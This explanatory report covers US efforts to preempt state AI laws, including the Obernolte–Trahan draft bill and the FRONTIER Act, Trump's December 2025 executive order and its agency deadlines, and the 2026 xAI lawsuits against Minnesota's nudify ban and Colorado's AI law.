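Fight for the Future opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The group signed Demand Progress' 18 June letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), with The Tech Oversight Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The letter does not quote Greer, and a statement by her on the draft or the White House offer is hard to find.

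The draft's three-year ban covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Federal rules would have replaced frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover the most advanced models. BIPA would almost certainly have survived, since it regulates the collection of biometric data by any company for any purpose.

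The signatories argued that the distinction between regulating AI development and regulating its use was unworkable. If a state forbade chatbots to explain how to build a bioweapon, they said, a company could comply only by training its model differently, and would therefore claim that the state was regulating development. This overstates the problem, because companies can also filter a model's output or withdraw the model from the state, and the word "specifically" would have helped the states in court. The signatories even worried about state laws that keep self-driving cars off the road unless they can stop safely, which are rules about use on almost any reading. They argued more persuasively that an attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case rather than spend years litigating what counts as development.

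They also wrote that Congress should not remove state laws until it was ready to offer "far stronger protections" in each area. This implies that a strong enough federal law could justify preemption, which Lane had not conceded. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, took a similar view of the draft, calling it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

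The sponsors narrowed the bill before they introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill limits preemption to new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on AI use and protections for minors. The June signatories had complained that the draft could not keep a dangerous product off the market. The new bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

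Trahan went further on 19 November, after elections that will give Democrats control of the House in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This is close to what Lane had asked for, though someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state might, for example, require fewer disclosures than Congress does but let injured people sue.

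## The executive order against state AI laws

On 19 November 2025, while Republican leaders in Congress were still trying to put preemption into the defense bill, the White House circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. President Trump signed a revised version on 11 December. A statement by Greer or Fight for the Future on either version is hard to find, though they may well have made one. Matt Lane's statement of 4 December opposed "preemption of state AI regulations" but did not mention the draft.

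### From the draft to the signed order

The six-page draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to Hendrix (2025) in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Much of it attacked particular states. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes passages that dismiss California's new transparency law as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The passages also blame such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that someone was stoking fear to get rules that suited them.

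The administration apparently paused the draft after it leaked, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 8 December, the day after House negotiators published a defense bill without preemption, Trump announced that he would sign an order, as Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) records.

The signed order gives the same jobs to the same agencies. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, noted that it adds a claim that differing state laws are especially hard on start-ups, as well as exceptions for some kinds of state law. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* also found more emphasis on working with Congress. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for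 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops the attack on California but still singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

The order's exception for child safety laws appears only in section 8, which concerns a bill the White House was to propose to Congress. The proposal could not call for overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such limit. At the signing, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said of children's safety laws, "we're not pushing back on that," but the order still allowed the Justice Department to sue over a state's chatbot rules for minors.

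### What Trump told the agencies to do

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment".

The commerce secretary had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. By the same date, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice denying states with listed laws their "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. This is the money a state has left after paying to build its networks.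 The threat was therefore smaller than the one Senator Cantwell had seen in the summer's Senate bill.

Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on the grants they control. A state that already had an objectionable law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. For example, a state with a law on hiring software that took a three-year grant on those terms could not act against employers that broke the law during those three years.

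Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding within 90 days of the Commerce list's publication to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FTC had until 11 March to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft the proposal for Congress, with no deadline.

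### The administration's reasons

At the signing, Trump said that AI developers could not succeed "if they had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states". Neither of the state laws singled out in the draft required an approval. Sacks described the burden better when he said that states had already passed more than 100 AI bills, since a start-up has to find out which of those laws apply to it.

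The administration's more unusual argument was that some states force AI models to produce falsehoods. Suppose a lender's model predicts that applicants from one neighborhood will default slightly more often, and most of those applicants are Black. The lender might raise their scores to avoid liability under Colorado's law. If the original prediction was accurate, this makes the scores less accurate, which supports the administration's argument. But models also make errors about groups that are scarce in their training data, and correcting those errors makes the scores more accurate. The lender could also leave the scores alone and change how much weight it gives them.

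### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said of the draft, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop." An executive order, unlike a federal statute, is only an instruction to the president's own officials. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only under powers Congress has given them. Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that that power covers what a developer must publish about an AI model. An FTC policy statement explains how the commission interprets a statute, but courts can interpret it differently.

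Another weakness of the argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws is that few federal regulations deal with AI. Trump took credit in the order's opening section for removing federal barriers to AI, and having fewer federal rules leaves less for state laws to conflict with.

The remaining argument against state AI laws is constitutional. Courts have long held that because Congress regulates interstate commerce, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade far more than the local benefit justifies. Transformer noted that the draft closely resembled a September proposal by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to use this doctrine against state AI laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the theory "flimsy and overly broad" and predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts".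 Precedent mostly supports Carson. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers who would have to change their methods were in other states. A company could still win against a state law that reached much further beyond the state's borders.

The funding conditions face a different objection, which is that Congress controls federal spending and an agency generally needs authority from Congress to add a condition to a grant. Trump's instruction on BEAD applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the law may not allow much. The Senate had voted to remove a similar BEAD condition five months earlier, which makes it harder to argue that Congress had already authorized one.

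### How it could still deter states

The order could change what states do even if the administration never won in court. The Center for American Progress said the order's main power was the threat of federal action. Ben Winters, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), said its only aim was "to punish and intimidate state lawmakers". A legislator considering an AI bill now has to consider the cost of defending it in court against the Justice Department and the chance of losing broadband money. These risks matter most in a state with a small legal staff and many homes without fast internet. Companies may also put off compliance if they think a court will soon block the law.

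The first reactions suggested that the larger states would not back down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's transparency law, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court" (Axios, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, 2025). Some of Trump's allies were also unhappy. Steve Bannon told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

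### Fight for the Future's arguments applied to an order

Given its general position, Fight for the Future almost certainly opposed the order. But its published arguments were about legislation, so applying them to an executive order requires inference.

Fight for the Future complained in its June email that the federal government wanted to remove state rules "without any alternative". That complaint fits the order well. Trump set out to check state laws "until such a national standard exists", and the order contains no protections for the public in the meantime. CSIS, a foreign-policy think tank, made a similar criticism, saying the order "puts the cart before the horse". The email's warning about broadband money also applies, but only to the leftover funds.

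Lane's argument that preemption "lowers the ceiling" would apply to a weak FCC standard or federal statute that overrode stricter state laws. It does not apply to the order itself, which sets no ceiling. People in Illinois, for example, can still sue under the state's biometric privacy law.

The email had also warned that a moratorium "could erase years of hard work" on facial recognition. An executive order cannot do that, and even the bill that Trump asked advisers to write would have to exempt a state's ban on facial recognition by its own police, because the ban governs the state's own use of AI. The bill would not have to exempt state limits on companies' use of the technology.

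The group's procedural objection, that preemption did not belong in a budget bill, does not directly apply to the executive order. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union raised the closest equivalent, objecting that Trump was pursuing a policy Congress had rejected "not once, but twice".

### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser*. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for publishing its list of state laws, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported in May that the list was still unpublished. This delayed other parts of the plan, because the BEAD penalty applies to states whose laws are on the list and the FCC's 90 days begin when it comes out. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's preemption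 efforts mentions no list, no FCC proceeding and no state that had lost money. The review may have missed them, but a state losing broadband money over an AI law would probably have made news.

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March. The FTC was nearly four months late when it voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which it had still not finalized in late November. In the draft, the commission warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. It used Colorado's law as its example, but the state had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

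Under the FTC's position, a company that obeyed state law could face a federal investigation. A lender could probably satisfy both governments by openly saying that it adjusts its scores for fairness, since a company deceives people only if it misleads them. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

States continued to pass AI laws. Since 1 October, Connecticut employers that file official notices of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

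### The Minnesota lawsuit

In Minnesota, the Justice Department came close to child safety, the subject Sacks had promised to leave alone. A state law that took effect on 1 August bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's xAI sued on free-speech grounds. On 18 August the department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The ban is not specifically a child-safety law, so the filing did not plainly break Sacks's promise.

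On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of whether other state AI laws would survive a challenge.

### Colorado

The federal government has intervened most directly in Colorado. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

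According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that the law was itself discriminatory because it pressed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex. The department did not rely on the interstate-commerce theory, although xAI had included such a claim. The law's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" gave some support to the department's argument, but a court could strike down that exemption and leave the rest of the law standing. Arguing equal protection also had a practical advantage, because federal law gives the department a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

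No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a standstill at the parties' request. Under it, Colorado's attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations of the 2024 law, or of any replacement passed in the same session, if they occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The judge's order is not limited to xAI, although Jenner & Block described the standstill as protecting that company.

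On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hastened the change, since Polis signed only 20 days after the Justice Department intervened. But Colorado's legislators had postponed the original law in 2025, before the executive order existed, so they already had doubts about it.

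Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October, and by mid-November xAI had not asked for an injunction. If the standstill is not changed, a company that breaks the new law in January, before any ruling, will face no state penalty for that violation even if Colorado eventually wins.
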